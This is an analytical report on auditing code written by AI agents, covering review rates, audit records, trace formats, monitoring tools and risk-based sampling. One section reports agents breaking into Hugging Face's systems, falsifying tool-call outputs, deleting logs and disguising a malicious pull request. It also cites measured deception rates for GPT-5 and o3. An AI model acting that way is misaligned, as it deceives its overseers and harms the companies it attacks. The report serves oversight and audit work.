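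The weighted figure describes more fairly how developers behave. But an auditor who has to vouch for a body of code needs the unweighted figure, because a fault in an unreviewed change can hurt users even if few people work on the project.

Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 "fleet operators", accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter. These accounts produced about 5% of merged changes in early 2024 and 15% in spring 2026. Another person reviewed roughly half of their changes in early 2024 but 20% in June 2026. The paper's monthly counts for June imply that these accounts were responsible for almost 40% of all the merged changes that nobody else reviewed. However, the researchers picked the accounts by volume and didn't check whether they used AI or whether the changes were routine. In repositories that were active throughout the study, the June review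 rate was 44%, so much of the fall comes from projects that were new or had been quiet.

Comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell more evenly, to 36% of the early 2024 level for AI changes and 46% for the rest by June 2026. Much of the fall happened because pull requests got bigger. The average change outside the fleet accounts grew from around 370 lines to more than 600. Over the same period, comments per reviewed pull request, calculated from the published totals, fell only from about 1.4 to about 1.1 for both AI and other changes. Some of the added lines come from code generators or outside libraries and may need no comment, and automated reviewers may have caught small faults first. Still, a reviewer who gives each change a similar amount of attention now gives each line much less.

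A colleague can still read everything an ordinary contributor submits. The median regular contributor in the study submitted about 6,300 lines in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026. At 200 to 400 lines an hour, reading 17,700 lines would take 44 to 89 hours, or 9% to 17% of a working quarter. That is a lot of reading, but a team could choose to do it, whereas reading the whole Bun port was not possible.

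### Has shallower review done any harm?

Newman and colleagues note that some people now see human review as the obstacle that keeps companies from benefiting from AI. If people review less and nothing goes wrong, the skipped review may not have been worth much.

The best evidence for this comes from the company with the doubling target, where the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly while human review declined. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change caused trouble. In the week after an AI-written change was merged, its author opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. That could mean the AI-written changes needed more repairs, but authors also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general. The difference between the two increases was too small to distinguish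 from chance, whether measured after one week or two.

This is decent evidence that quality didn't collapse. If the unreviewed third of the changes had been badly broken, programs would have stopped working and somebody would have undone the changes.

A stable revert rate is much weaker evidence that quality held steady, because someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change. Suppose 2% of changes contain a serious fault and people notice half of those faults within two weeks. At most 1% of changes are then reverted in that time. If the fault rate doubles to 4% but people notice only a quarter of the faults, the maximum is still 1%. With fewer people reading the changes, a smaller share of faults would be noticed, although tests and user complaints would still catch some. If the clinic's new feature moved the wrong appointment for a mother and son who share a phone, a receptionist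 might move it back by hand, and no revert would be recorded.

The check on follow-up fixes also misses repairs made by another developer, in another repository or after the second week. He and colleagues had no data from the company's bug tracker, and none on outages or how hard the code had become to maintain. They say they cannot rule out a loss of quality.

Another of their results is less reassuring. At April 2026 levels of AI use, the model gives 1.8 times as many pull requests per developer as before, but 2.6 times as many bug fixes and only 1.4 times as many reverts. Developers may have been fixing old bugs that nobody previously had time for, or they may have been fixing new ones, asking an agent for a quick repair where they would once have reverted the change. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. AI tools also give pull requests clearer titles, which makes fixes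 easier to count and may account for some of the increase.

Other evidence is mixed. Jellyfish's post reported that code quality did not seem to be suffering. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a study of over 10,000 developers by Faros AI, another analytics vendor, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and had 9% more bugs. If both figures count the same teams' work in the same way, bugs per pull request fell by about 45%, but the total number of bugs, which is what affects users, still rose. Bodkin and colleagues point to a 2014 study of three open-source projects in which participation in review helped predict how many defects appeared after release, but that study long predates coding agents.

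The strongest sign that human review still matters is that the share of pull requests reviewers sent back nearly doubled in Chen and Stratton's data. That share would have fallen if AI-written code had left reviewers with little to correct. Reviewers must have sent some pull requests back over style or taste, but they presumably sent others back because of real faults. When a change skips human review, such faults go uncorrected unless a test or an AI reviewer catches them.

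The evidence so far supports only the claim that a company can cut back human review sharply without an obvious breakdown within a year. It doesn't show that the changes no human reviewed are as sound as the others. To find out, someone would have to carefully read a random sample of those unreviewed changes. At the company with the doubling target, an average pull request changed about 290 lines in April 2026, so reading 200 of them would take one person roughly four to seven weeks. Without doing this, an auditor there could report that 32% of changes had no human review, but not how many of those were faulty.

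## The records an auditor needs and the tools to read them

To judge a sample of unreviewed changes, an auditor needs records of what people wanted and what the agents did. In most teams, the request is in a chat or a ticket, the trace is on the agent provider's servers, and the approval is on the code-hosting site. An audit file brings these records together for a single change.

### The audit file for one change

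The table lists what the file should hold and the question each item helps the auditor answer. The right-hand column shows an invented file for the clinic's rescheduling feature.

| Item | Question it answers | Entry for the clinic's change |
|---|---|---|
| Original request and later changes | What did somebody ask for, and who changed it? | Product manager, 3 March: two sentences. On 4 March she adds the 24-hour limit. |
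| Approved plan | What did a person agree to before the work began? | Version 2, 4 March: "A reply moves the sender's appointment." Names nine files. |
| Agent identities and permissions | Which agents acted, and what could they reach at the time? | One coding agent and one reviewing agent. Both could read a test database. Neither could open patient records or send real texts. |
| Tool calls and results | What did the agents do? | 212 calls, with inputs and results, on the clinic's log server. The system refused two. |
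| Versions and provenance | Which models and which code produced the version in use? | Model versions, starting and merged versions of the code, fingerprint of the released program. |
| Checks run and not run | What did somebody test, and what did nobody test? | 38 tests passed on the clinic's build server. Nobody tested shared phones or the clock change. |
| Human approvals | Who accepted what, and what had they read? | Product manager: plan, merge and release. She read the plan and the agent's summary, but no code. |
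| Known exceptions | What remains open, and who must settle it? | The request doesn't cover shared phones. The code moves the earliest appointment under the number. Product manager to decide. |

The entry on exceptions saves the most work, because the product manager can settle the shared-phone question in a minute once she sees it written down. The agent can draft this entry if instructed to list every decision the request left open. The list will omit any decisions the agent didn't identify as decisions, so the auditor should treat it as a starting point.

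Comparing entries also exposes gaps. Here the plan names nine files, but the agent changed eleven, and the record of tool calls should show why it changed the other two.

Some records, such as an agent's permissions, are hard to recover later. An administration page shows what the agent is allowed to do today, but the auditor needs to know what it was allowed to do during the run. The file should also distinguish "none" from a blank, because an empty list of refused calls could mean either that the system refused nothing or that nobody recorded the refusals.

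### Formats for traces and provenance

Open standards already exist for parts of this file. OpenTelemetry is a common format for recording what running software does. Its traces consist of spans, each describing one operation with its start and end times and a link to the operation that triggered it. The project's conventions for AI add standard names for details such as the agent, the model, the tool and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). One span would cover the clinic agent's whole run, with a span beneath it for each model call and tool use.

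An auditor can see from this that the agent queried a database at 14:02, but perhaps not which patients it looked up. The conventions make it optional to record the text of messages and the inputs and outputs of tools, and advise software to leave them out by default. This protects patients' privacy but removes much of what the auditor needs. The conventions also cover only operations, so they don't include the approved plan or the reasons for a person's approval.

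SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) addresses the risk that the program people run wasn't built from the code somebody reviewed. The build system writes a provenance record of which source code it used and how it built the program. The record includes the program's cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. At build level one, the record only has to exist. At level two, a hosted build service signs it. At level three, the service also keeps the signing key away from the build steps that the project defines. This matters if an agent can edit those steps, because with access to the key it could forge the record.

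With this record, the clinic's auditor can confirm that the version patients use came from the merged code. Build provenance doesn't show whether an agent wrote that code or what prompt the agent received. A newer part of SLSA covers source code. Its highest level requires two trusted people to agree to each change, but it can't show how carefully they read the change.

in-toto covers the sequence of steps. The project's owner signs a layout listing the steps, who may perform each one and which files should pass between them. Whoever performs a step then signs a record of the files that went in and came out. Suppose the clinic's layout requires its own build server to test exactly the merged files. Verification fails if that record is missing or if the agent signed it instead. in-toto is therefore good at exposing checks that nobody ran, provided somebody thought to put them in the layout.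 It can't show whether the tests were any good. Projects can also define their own signed statements in in-toto's format, for example to name the model, the prompt and the approver.

A signature shows who vouched for a record and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the record was true when they signed it.

### Who produced the evidence

An auditor should give the most weight to records that the agent couldn't have altered. For example, the company that delivers a clinic's texts keeps its own list of messages, and the clinic's patient database keeps an access log. If the agent reports that it sent no real texts and the delivery company lists forty, the auditor should trust the company's list. But such records are narrow. An access log can show that the agent opened a patient's record, but not why.

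Results that someone other than the agent can reproduce come next. If the clinic's build server reruns the tests on the merged code and they pass, the auditor doesn't have to rely on the agent's own report of the test run. A passing run doesn't show whether the tests check the right things.

The agent's summary and stated reasoning are the weakest evidence, although they may be the only record of why it did something. An admission is stronger evidence than a claim of success, so if an agent reports that it skipped a test, it probably did.

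Agents can falsify parts of a trace, so a trace doesn't always belong near the top of this ranking, even though the harness records it and the agent doesn't. In a case from July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts and found that at least 96, or roughly 7%, contained tool calls that the agents had falsified. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST".

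The falsified calls the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached their answers. Many also edited or deleted log files they could reach, but this didn't affect the transcripts the investigators used, because OpenAI recorded those separately. Separate recording protected the transcripts from later editing, but the agents could still interfere with a result before it reached the recorder. An auditor needs to ask where the recording happens as well as where the team stores the record.

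Measurements of false reports are less complete. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it estimated that 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses in typical ChatGPT traffic were deceptive, for instance by misstating what the model had done, compared with 4.8% for its older model o3. If each of a project's fifty reports had an independent 2.1% chance of being false, there would be a 65% chance that at least one was. The rate can be far higher when a task is impossible. When images were removed from questions about charts, o3 still gave confident answers 87% of the time and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. OpenAI was measuring its own models, which newer ones have since replaced, and the figures come from chat, where a false claim is usually easier to catch than in a long agent run.

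Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, checked the references in a research manuscript written by an agent. The agent had been told to submit a manuscript only after reviewing it and judging it worthy of acceptance at a conference. The researchers verified 20 of the 46 references in public registries and matched 8 by title, but could not confirm the other 18. They also could not confirm 4 of the 69 references in the human-written paper on which they had based the task. A missing registry entry doesn't prove that a reference is invented, but the agent's approval of its own manuscript did not remove the need to look up the references.

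Some agents in the Hugging Face attack gave their changes misleading descriptions. One submitted a malicious pull request titled "Draft: CI diagnostics", which suggests routine checks of the build system. A reviewer who judged the change by its title and description would have seen nothing wrong.

The same agents were much franker in their private reasoning, the text a model writes before it acts. They wrote openly about cheating, and a search found no evidence that they manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why the agents were so frank, but they note that OpenAI tries not to train on this text. The frankness could disappear if training rewarded reasoning that looks good. Auditors may also see less of the reasoning than these investigators did, because some suppliers provide only a summary.

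### What reviewers check when the author is an AI

Reviewers already say they judge evidence differently when an AI wrote the change. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, asking each person matching questions about pull requests by people and by AI. Of those surveyed, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests.

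| Answer | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| My own reasoning through the critical cases is enough to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are enough to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| I would block a change if I couldn't verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| I would approve it and note the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| I run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
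| I ask for clarification | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| I rewrite part of the logic myself to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

Respondents look at tests more often when the author is an AI but are less willing to base approval on them. This makes sense if the agent also wrote the tests. One respondent said, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." They also spend less of their review time on the pull request's description and more on running the code.

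Reviewers ask for clarification less often because the person who submitted the change may be unable to provide it. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause a review for 29.3% of respondents when an AI wrote the change and for 14.6% when a human did. When deciding how far to trust an AI-authored change, 57.5% considered the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, while 32.3% considered the tool's reputation. An audit file should therefore name a person who can answer for the change.

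These answers probably reflect the standard reviewers endorse better than what they do, since other evidence suggests that their behaviour changes less than they say. At the software company that set out to double its output, an AI label made little difference to how much human review a pull request got. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept changes labelled as human or AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more wrong changes when the code was more complex.

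The most popular answer is hard to audit, because a reviewer who reasons through the critical cases in her head leaves no record except an approval. If she writes one line naming the cases she considered, the auditor can tell whether she thought of, for example, a mother and son who share a phone.

### Searching long traces

A person can skim the clinic agent's 212 tool calls, but traces often run to hundreds of pages. Several tools now use language models to search them. Inspect Scout lets users write scanners that pull recorded facts from stored transcripts or ask a model to label what happened in them. Docent, from the research lab Transluce, lets users interactively explore patterns of behaviour across many transcripts.

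Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and the company Meridian Labs built Transect on top of Inspect Scout to help people follow a single long run. The user first writes a specification that describes the task and defines categories of activity, such as "debugging" or "writing up". Some scanners then extract facts already in the log, such as how many tokens each step contains or when a person messaged the agent. Others use a language model to sort the agent's steps into the categories. Transect puts all of this on one timeline and links each label to the transcript passage it describes.

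Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated it on the run that produced the manuscript with the unconfirmed references. The main agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents, which generated 89% of the run's 13 million tokens. The timeline showed that the run began with a long period of permissions and setup, but that most of the tokens went on writing and reviewing the manuscript. The model labelled only two of the main agent's 580 outputs "hypothesising". Someone reading the raw transcript could miss how rare these were, because it is hard to notice an absence. But the agent may also have formed hypotheses in steps that the model labelled as something else, since each step could have only one main label.

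The labelling model classified each step five times and gave 82% of the steps the same research-activity label every time. This measures how consistent the labels are, not whether they are correct. Checking correctness would require comparing them with labels assigned independently by people, which the demonstration did not do.

Two of Transect's default settings could mislead an auditor. If a task has several recorded attempts and the user doesn't choose one, the software analyses the earliest successful attempt, although an auditor may care more about the failures. It also labels each sub-agent by the instructions it received, so a sub-agent told to survey the literature that spent its run debugging would still appear as a literature survey. Two auditors can also reach different conclusions from the same trace if they choose different labelling models or category definitions, so the audit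 file should record both choices.

### Ledgers that a model writes once

An auditor sometimes has to check finished work against a new rule. Suppose the clinic decides in June that agents may send texts only to test numbers, and wants to know whether any earlier run broke that rule. Having a model reread every trace for every new rule takes a lot of compute. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tests a method meant to use less. One model reads each trace once, without knowing any of the rules, and writes a ledger of about 1,100 tokens that records the agent's actions, with their recipients, amounts and outcomes. For each new rule, a reader model then checks only the ledger.

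They tested the method on 900 traces, 300 from each of three collections. SHADE-Arena includes both innocent runs and runs in which the agent completed a hidden harmful task alongside its assigned one. In τ-bench, agents serve airline and retail customers, and in τ²-bench they support telecom customers who also take actions themselves. A script used the tool records to determine whether each run broke each rule.

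The writer and the reader were both Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small open model from Google. Nagarajan and colleagues compared this setup with the same model reading the full trace. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen run that broke the rule gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen run that kept it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last row of the table comes from a separate collection of 159 runs in which agents operated a computer.

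| What the model checked | Ledger | Full trace |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against single actions, in customer service | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Rules that combine several facts, in SHADE-Arena | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| No email to an address the user hadn't mentioned, in SHADE-Arena | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Harmful side tasks, in computer use | 0.77 | 0.90 |

The small model was significantly more accurate with the ledger than with the full trace on four of eight sets of rules, probably because it had less irrelevant text to search. There was no significant difference on the other four. When the model first listed the relevant actions in the full trace, its accuracy was no longer significantly different from its accuracy with the ledger on the sets tested this way, but this required reading about 30,000 tokens for every check in SHADE-Arena.

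How many tokens a ledger saves depends on how many rules need checking. In SHADE-Arena, checking one rule takes about 30,100 tokens with the full trace and 34,000 with a ledger, of which roughly 31,900 go to writing the ledger and 2,100 to the reader. For *k* separate checks, the totals are about 30,100 × *k* with the trace and 31,900 + 2,100 × *k* with the ledger. The ledger uses fewer tokens in total from the second check onward, and by the eighth it has used about 49,000, compared with 241,000 for the trace. The saving can disappear if all the rules are known at once, because a model can check several of them in a single reading of the trace.

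With the threshold set to allow false alarms in at most 10% of innocent runs, the ledger method caught 60% of violations of the combined rules in SHADE-Arena, while a larger model reading the full traces caught 45%. But an auditor should be cautious, because ledgers can leave out evidence. In a check of 611 actions, the ledger recorded the recipient, amount or file together with the action only 71% of the time. Ledgers also did worse than full traces when the evidence lay in long file contents or in what a message said, and some didn't record whether the agent or the customer had acted. Anything the writer leaves out is missing from every later check, so Nagarajan and colleagues advise organisations to keep the original traces. They didn't test agents that try to hide evidence from the writer.

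Auditors may not need a language model for simple rules. Where the log recorded the inputs to each tool, a script that listed them did slightly better than the ledger, at lower cost, on rules about single actions in customer service. But the script did no better than chance on rules that combined several facts.

The ledger experiments used models as readers, and the Transect demonstration had no comparison group of human reviewers. Neither study measured whether an auditor finds more faults, or finds them faster, with the tool than without it. There seems to be no published trial of that kind for Docent or Inspect Scout either.

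### Six days with the Hugging Face transcripts

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had to rely on AI to read the records. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a test of hacking skills, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Two of the three investigators came from METR and the third from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI and spent six days at its offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. They published their report on 26 August.

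OpenAI gave the investigators the contents of the message board, the transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and free use of its model GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. They also spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and limited direct quotations of raw reasoning to thirty. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

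The investigators could not read every transcript, because most were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the transcripts had averaged just one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed more than 30 working years to read them all. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with transcripts, and then read selected passages themselves. They estimate that this used about $400,000 of computing credit. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators ran out of time to read much of what it wrote for some of the searches.

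The investigators did well to check whether their evidence was complete. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack to those transcripts, and a larger check by OpenAI put the share at roughly 30%, so the first selection had missed most of the activity. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen with a simple search for any agent that used the board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them and identified the probable author of another six. With one miss in 100, they could be 95% confident that agents outside the set had written less than 5% of the messages.

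The AI analysts were less dependable. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. One analyst's description of the malicious pull request titled "Draft: CI diagnostics" didn't make clear that the agent was being deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the board had approved the request. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation, so it may have had a conflict of interest as an analyst. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but can't rule them out.

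They could not establish why a large group of agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, or whether they had missed subtler falsifications. Their conclusion that agents rarely tried to hide from humans also depends on searches by the same AI analysts. They agreed with OpenAI to leave several questions aside, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. The Decoder reports that METR has acknowledged that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

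Even the order of events took work to recover, because the transcripts lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these times from moments when an agent saw a clock, such as when it checked the date on its computer. In their tests, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, but the worst was about nine hours off. If the logging system had stored a time with every tool call, they would not have needed to estimate.

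## Choosing what to examine: risk ranking and sampling

An auditor with complete records still has time to examine only some of them. Financial auditors decide how much to examine by estimating how likely a serious fault is and how likely the existing checks are to have missed it, and by deciding how much risk of a wrong conclusion they can accept.

### The audit risk model

Audit risk is the chance that an auditor approves work that contains a serious fault. The standard model treats it as a product:

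audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

*AS 1101*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, defines inherent, control and detection risk. Applied to software, inherent risk is the chance that a serious fault arises. Control risk is the chance that the project's own tests and reviews fail to stop it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor also misses it.

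Suppose the clinic's auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. The request for the rescheduling feature was vague, so she puts inherent risk at 80%. She thinks the tests and the reviewing agent would miss a serious fault half the time, which makes control risk 50%. Multiplying inherent risk by control risk gives a 40% chance that a serious fault exists and has passed the project's checks. Her allowable detection risk is therefore 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or 12.5%, which means her own examination can miss at most one in eight such faults.

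Nobody can measure the 80% or the 50% directly. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, describes such assessments as subjective and cautions that the model leaves some factors out. A project's past faults offer some guidance, but the record includes only the faults people noticed, and it may be of little use once the agents run on a new model. If the clinic's checks really miss 80% of serious faults, the audit risk is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.125, or 8%, while the auditor's papers still show 5%. She can also reduce her own work by being optimistic about the checks. The cautious choice is to give no credit for anything she hasn't verified. With inherent and control risk both at 100%, detection risk has to be 5%.

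Detection risk also concerns only the faults that got past the project's checks, which are probably harder to find than average. An auditor who only reruns the agent's tests will miss whatever those tests missed the first time, so her detection risk is close to 100%.

### How many changes to examine

Suppose a fraction *p* of all changes are faulty. A change picked at random is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such changes are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the sample contains at least one faulty change is therefore

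1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

To have a 95% chance of finding a fault, the auditor must examine enough changes that (1 − *p*)^*n* is 0.05 or less, where *p* is the fault rate and *n* is the number of changes examined. So *n* must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). For a 1% fault rate this gives 298.1, so the auditor must examine 299 changes. A quick approximation is three divided by the fault rate.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every fault she reads. If she recognises only half, *p* in the formula becomes *p*/2, the chance that a random change is faulty and she notices the fault.

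| Fault rate | Changes needed if the auditor recognises every fault | Changes needed if she recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Financial auditors work with similar numbers. In a PCAOB example, an auditor who can tolerate a 5% failure rate in a control, and finds no failures in a sample of 60, may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low. The board also points out that an auditor can examine every item and still miss a fault, but it considers that good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. That seems optimistic for code, because even careful readers in the research on inspection speeds caught only somewhat more than half of the defects. The right-hand column is therefore probably more realistic.

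The risk model gives the auditor an acceptable detection risk, which is then used to calculate the sample size. If the clinic's auditor treats a fault rate of 1% as serious, a detection risk of 12.5% requires a sample of 207 changes. A detection risk of 5%, with no credit for the project's own checks, requires 299. The total number of changes hardly matters unless it is small, so a sample of 299 works about as well for a million changes as for 10,000.

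### A month of 10,000 changes

Suppose agents merge 10,000 changes in a month, and 200 of them touch payments, access rights or the deletion of data. A fault in any of these could do serious harm, so the auditor examines all 200. Financial auditors do the same with items too important to leave to random sampling, such as an invoice large enough to distort the accounts. The auditor then picks 299 of the other 9,800 changes at random.

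Suppose she finds no faults in the 299. If 1% or more of the 9,800 changes were faulty, she would have had at least a 95% chance of drawing one. But her clean sample is still compatible with about 98 faulty changes (1% of 9,800), even if she recognised every fault in it. If she recognises only half of the faults, the figure is about 196. The real number may be far lower, but she would need a bigger sample to show it.

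If she finds one faulty change, the 95% upper limit rises from about 1% to about 1.6%, or roughly 155 changes. She also needs to find out what caused the fault, because a misunderstood rule may have affected every change that relied on it, while a typing slip is weak evidence of faults elsewhere.

She read all 200 sensitive changes, so her result for them has no sampling error, but it still depends on her ability to recognise a fault. If four are faulty and she usually recognises half the faults she reads, she should expect to miss two.

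Under this plan, carefully reading the 499 changes would occupy two to five people for the whole month, if the changes are as long as the average pull request at the company that set out to double its output.

The sample also covers only what is on the list she draws from. Financial auditors can't find missing invoices by sampling the recorded ones, so they start from another source, such as shipping documents. Similarly, an auditor who samples merged pull requests will never see a setting that an agent changed directly on a live system. Meta (2025) names configuration changes, alongside code, as a large source of its production incidents. To cover direct changes, the auditor also has to sample from the live systems' access logs.

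### Scoring changes by risk

A simple rule picked out the 200 sensitive changes based on what they touched. Meta once used a similar rule during busy periods such as Black Friday, holding back changes to parts of the code that experts had listed as risky. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) reports that the lists needed constant updating and reflected what the experts perceived as risky. The rule also held back harmless changes, such as a new comment in a risky file.

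Meta replaced the lists with the Diff Risk Score, an estimate of how likely a change is to cause a severe incident for users ("diff" is Meta's word for a pull request). One version was a statistical model with about a dozen inputs, including how many files and lines the change touched, the author's experience with those files, and whether earlier changes to them had caused incidents. Researchers at Meta then trained language models on past changes, labelled by whether they had caused an incident, so that the score could also account for the code itself.

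To test the models, Abreu and colleagues ranked past changes by score and counted how many incident-causing changes fell in the riskiest part of the ranking. The right-hand column is calculated from the improvement they report for their best language model.

| Share of changes held back | Incidents caught by random choice | By the statistical model | By the best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
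| Riskiest 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26% |
| Riskiest 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42% |
| Riskiest 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 89% |

The score has probably improved since. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of its performance in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. At that level, a flagged change is more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, which is a large gain for an auditor with little time. But if ten of the month's 10,000 changes would cause an incident, the 1,000 with the highest scores would be expected to include only six of them, leaving four among the 9,000 the auditor doesn't read.

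A score trained on past incidents also has gaps, because its training data treats a faulty change as safe if nobody recorded a resulting incident. This would happen if the clinic's receptionist moved a wrong appointment back by hand without reporting it. An auditor should therefore use a risk score to add changes to the random sample, never to replace it.

At Amazon Prime Video, Kurup, Suh and colleagues also studied how to assess the risk of releasing changes, including during live events (*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, 2026).

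### What happens when people act on the scores

Meta has used the score in two opposite ways, to send more human attention to risky changes and to remove it from safe ones.

The better evidence, from a randomised trial, concerns risky changes. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues took the riskiest 5% of changes over five weeks, 15,794 in all, and randomly assigned about half to an extra review process. Software picked an additional reviewer for each of these, though engineers complained that it often didn't choose the best person. Engineers who tried to merge a change without dealing with the warning saw a message that they could bypass by giving a reason.

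Reviewers of these changes wrote 6% more comments, and authors abandoned 13% more of the changes. The share whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold rose by about 10%. All three are relative increases. The time reviewers spent actively reading rose by only 1%. The trial shows that a risk score can change how people handle a code change, but it didn't measure whether fewer incidents followed.

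Meta first reduced scrutiny of safe changes during code freezes, the periods when it stops most changes to its systems. It reports that the risk score let developers merge more than 10,000 changes during one freeze in 2024 with "minimal production impact", though it gives no figure for the impact. A later system, RADAR, merges some changes without human review. To qualify, a change must meet fixed rules, have a low enough risk score and pass an AI review. By default, a person's own change has to be among the safest 5%, while a change made by an agent from an approved standard prompt with a good record need only be among the safest 50%.

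Adams and colleagues report that RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The reviewed changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and people reverted them at a third of the rate. These ratios are weaker evidence for automatic approval than they appear, because RADAR handles changes that were safer to begin with. Before RADAR existed, the half of changes that the best model in the 2024 test ranked safest caused incidents at about an eighth of the rate of the other half. RADAR's rules also exclude sensitive code, such as code subject to financial-reporting law, so selection could explain much of the difference. The ratios also cover all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it didn't merge itself.

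Meta also relaxed one of RADAR's thresholds, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not suffer. They report only overall incident and revert rates, not separate rates from before and after the threshold was relaxed. An auditor could test the claim more directly by randomly assigning some eligible changes to full human review and comparing what the reviewers find with what RADAR let through.

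### What reviewers put off

In most teams, reviewers choose what to examine without a score. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports more answers from what appears to be the survey of 239 practitioners discussed earlier. Respondents rated how likely they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated checks. The table gives the share who said they would be likely or very likely to accept it.

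| Type of change | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79% | 62% |
| Reorganised code with no intended change in behaviour | 52% | 20% |
| Performance improvement | 23% | 12% |
| Complex new feature | 12% | 8% |
| Login or security code | 8% | 5% |

The type of change mattered more to respondents than whether a human or an AI wrote it. They were cautious about security code from either, and fairly relaxed about cleanup even from an AI. The largest gap between human and AI authors was for reorganised code, where the case for accepting the change rests entirely on the claim that nothing else has changed. These gaps may overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the questions about AI came second and asked specifically about extra explanation from a human.

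Meta's practice on reorganised code differs from these survey answers. RADAR's AI reviewer treats a reorganisation as a sign of safety if it finds that the code's behaviour stays the same, while only a fifth of the survey's respondents would accept such a change from an AI without more explanation. Both positions can be reasonable, since the AI reviewer reads the code before accepting that its behaviour is unchanged. But an auditor at a company with such a system should make sure the random sample includes some of these changes.

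Rahman and colleagues also asked what makes reviewers postpone or skip an AI-written pull request. The most common reason, chosen by 65%, was a vague or generic description. Very large changes that nobody had split up and behaviour changes without tests were each chosen by 51%. Only 8% said they try to review every pull request fairly regardless. Before starting a review, 67% wanted automated checks to have passed, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code.

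These are sensible ways to protect a reviewer's time, but they favor changes that are easy to review. A dangerous change with a clear description and passing tests goes to the front of the queue, and an agent can write a clear description for any change. A postponed change may also be merged later by somebody in a hurry. The auditor should therefore sample the postponed changes separately and find out what happened to them.

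Some respondents proposed rules closer to an auditor's needs. Of 171 who suggested a change to their team's guidelines, 15% wanted to send risky changes to a particular person, such as the owner of the security code, and a third wanted evidence suited to the type of change, such as a plan for undoing a change to a database. These are proposals and self-reports, so they don't show whether such rules catch more faults.

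### Where sampling fails

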